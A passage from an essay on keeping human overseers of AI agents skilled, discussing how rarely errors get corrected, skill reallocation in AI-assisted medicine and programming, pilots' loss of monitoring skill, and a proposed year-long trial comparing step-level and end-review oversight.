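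Correcting a step practises the most useful combination of abilities, but the officer gets this practice only when the agent makes a mistake and he notices it. Suppose he runs one 40-step task a week, 50 weeks a year, with an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time. The agent will make about 20 mistakes a year. If he catches half of them, he makes ten corrections, spread across everything the agent does. At 99.9 percent accuracy, he makes only one. With a good agent, corrections are therefore too rare to keep him in practice, but he can stay in practice by doing steps himself, which he can schedule whether or not the agent has made a mistake.

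### Skills that oversight can do without

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor with AI might scan each image less closely but take more care to expose hidden parts of the bowel and decide what a growth is. Van de Sande and colleagues see no harm in this, provided hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

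Their distinction is sensible, but they go too far in claiming that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues reported a drop in detection and no improvement in anything else.

Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction for programmers. They left code writing out of their quiz, partly because programmers can easily fix syntax errors with an AI query or a web search, and they expect remembering syntax to matter less. The quiz instead tests debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to supervise an AI's work.

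By the same reasoning, the officer can safely forget how to format a chart or write a lookup formula. He still needs to know how each branch keeps its books, what a fair comparison requires and roughly what the totals should be. He also needs to read the agent's steps well enough to trace an odd figure back to its source. Practice in using agents does not seem to replace this knowledge, since in *Looks Fine to Me* it made no detectable difference to how many hidden defects people fixed.

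People may first lose the skills they need to supervise automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft, which an autopilot does well, but many could not keep track of the flight or deal with a faulty instrument, as a supervisor must. Both this study and the programming experiment were small, but their findings are consistent.

Whether the officer must also be able to do the whole comparison alone depends on the company. The World Economic Forum article's test for every overseer is whether they could still do the job without the AI. Catching mistakes requires less than that, since someone who has forgotten how to draw the chart can still spot the wrong currency. The stricter test is right if the officer would have to finish the memo on deadline when the agent breaks down.

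### A trial that could settle the question

None of these studies compares people who act at individual steps with people who review finished work. The argument that step-level involvement preserves skill therefore relies on inference from people doing other kinds of work.

A company with a large finance department could run the missing trial. It would first test everyone without an agent, on building a comparison and on finding errors in one, and then randomly assign them to four groups for a year. One group would review finished runs, one would approve every step, and one would be able to correct any step. The fourth would do one important step of each run by hand, such as deciding how to combine the files. All four would have the same amount of time per run, because a group that spent longer on the work might do better for that reason alone.

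Every three months, the researchers would repeat the tests with new material. They would also stop a run halfway and ask people to finish it themselves, and plant errors in ordinary runs to see who noticed. The tests would have to include omissions as well as strange numbers.

The trial would need about 115 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two forms of oversight half as large as the difference between Shen and Tamkin's AI and no-AI groups. It would also last only a year, which is short compared with a career.

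At the end, the researchers should take the agent away for a month and test everyone again. People who had only fallen into careless habits should recover quickly, as the Norwegian doctors may have done, while those who had lost the skill would have to relearn it.
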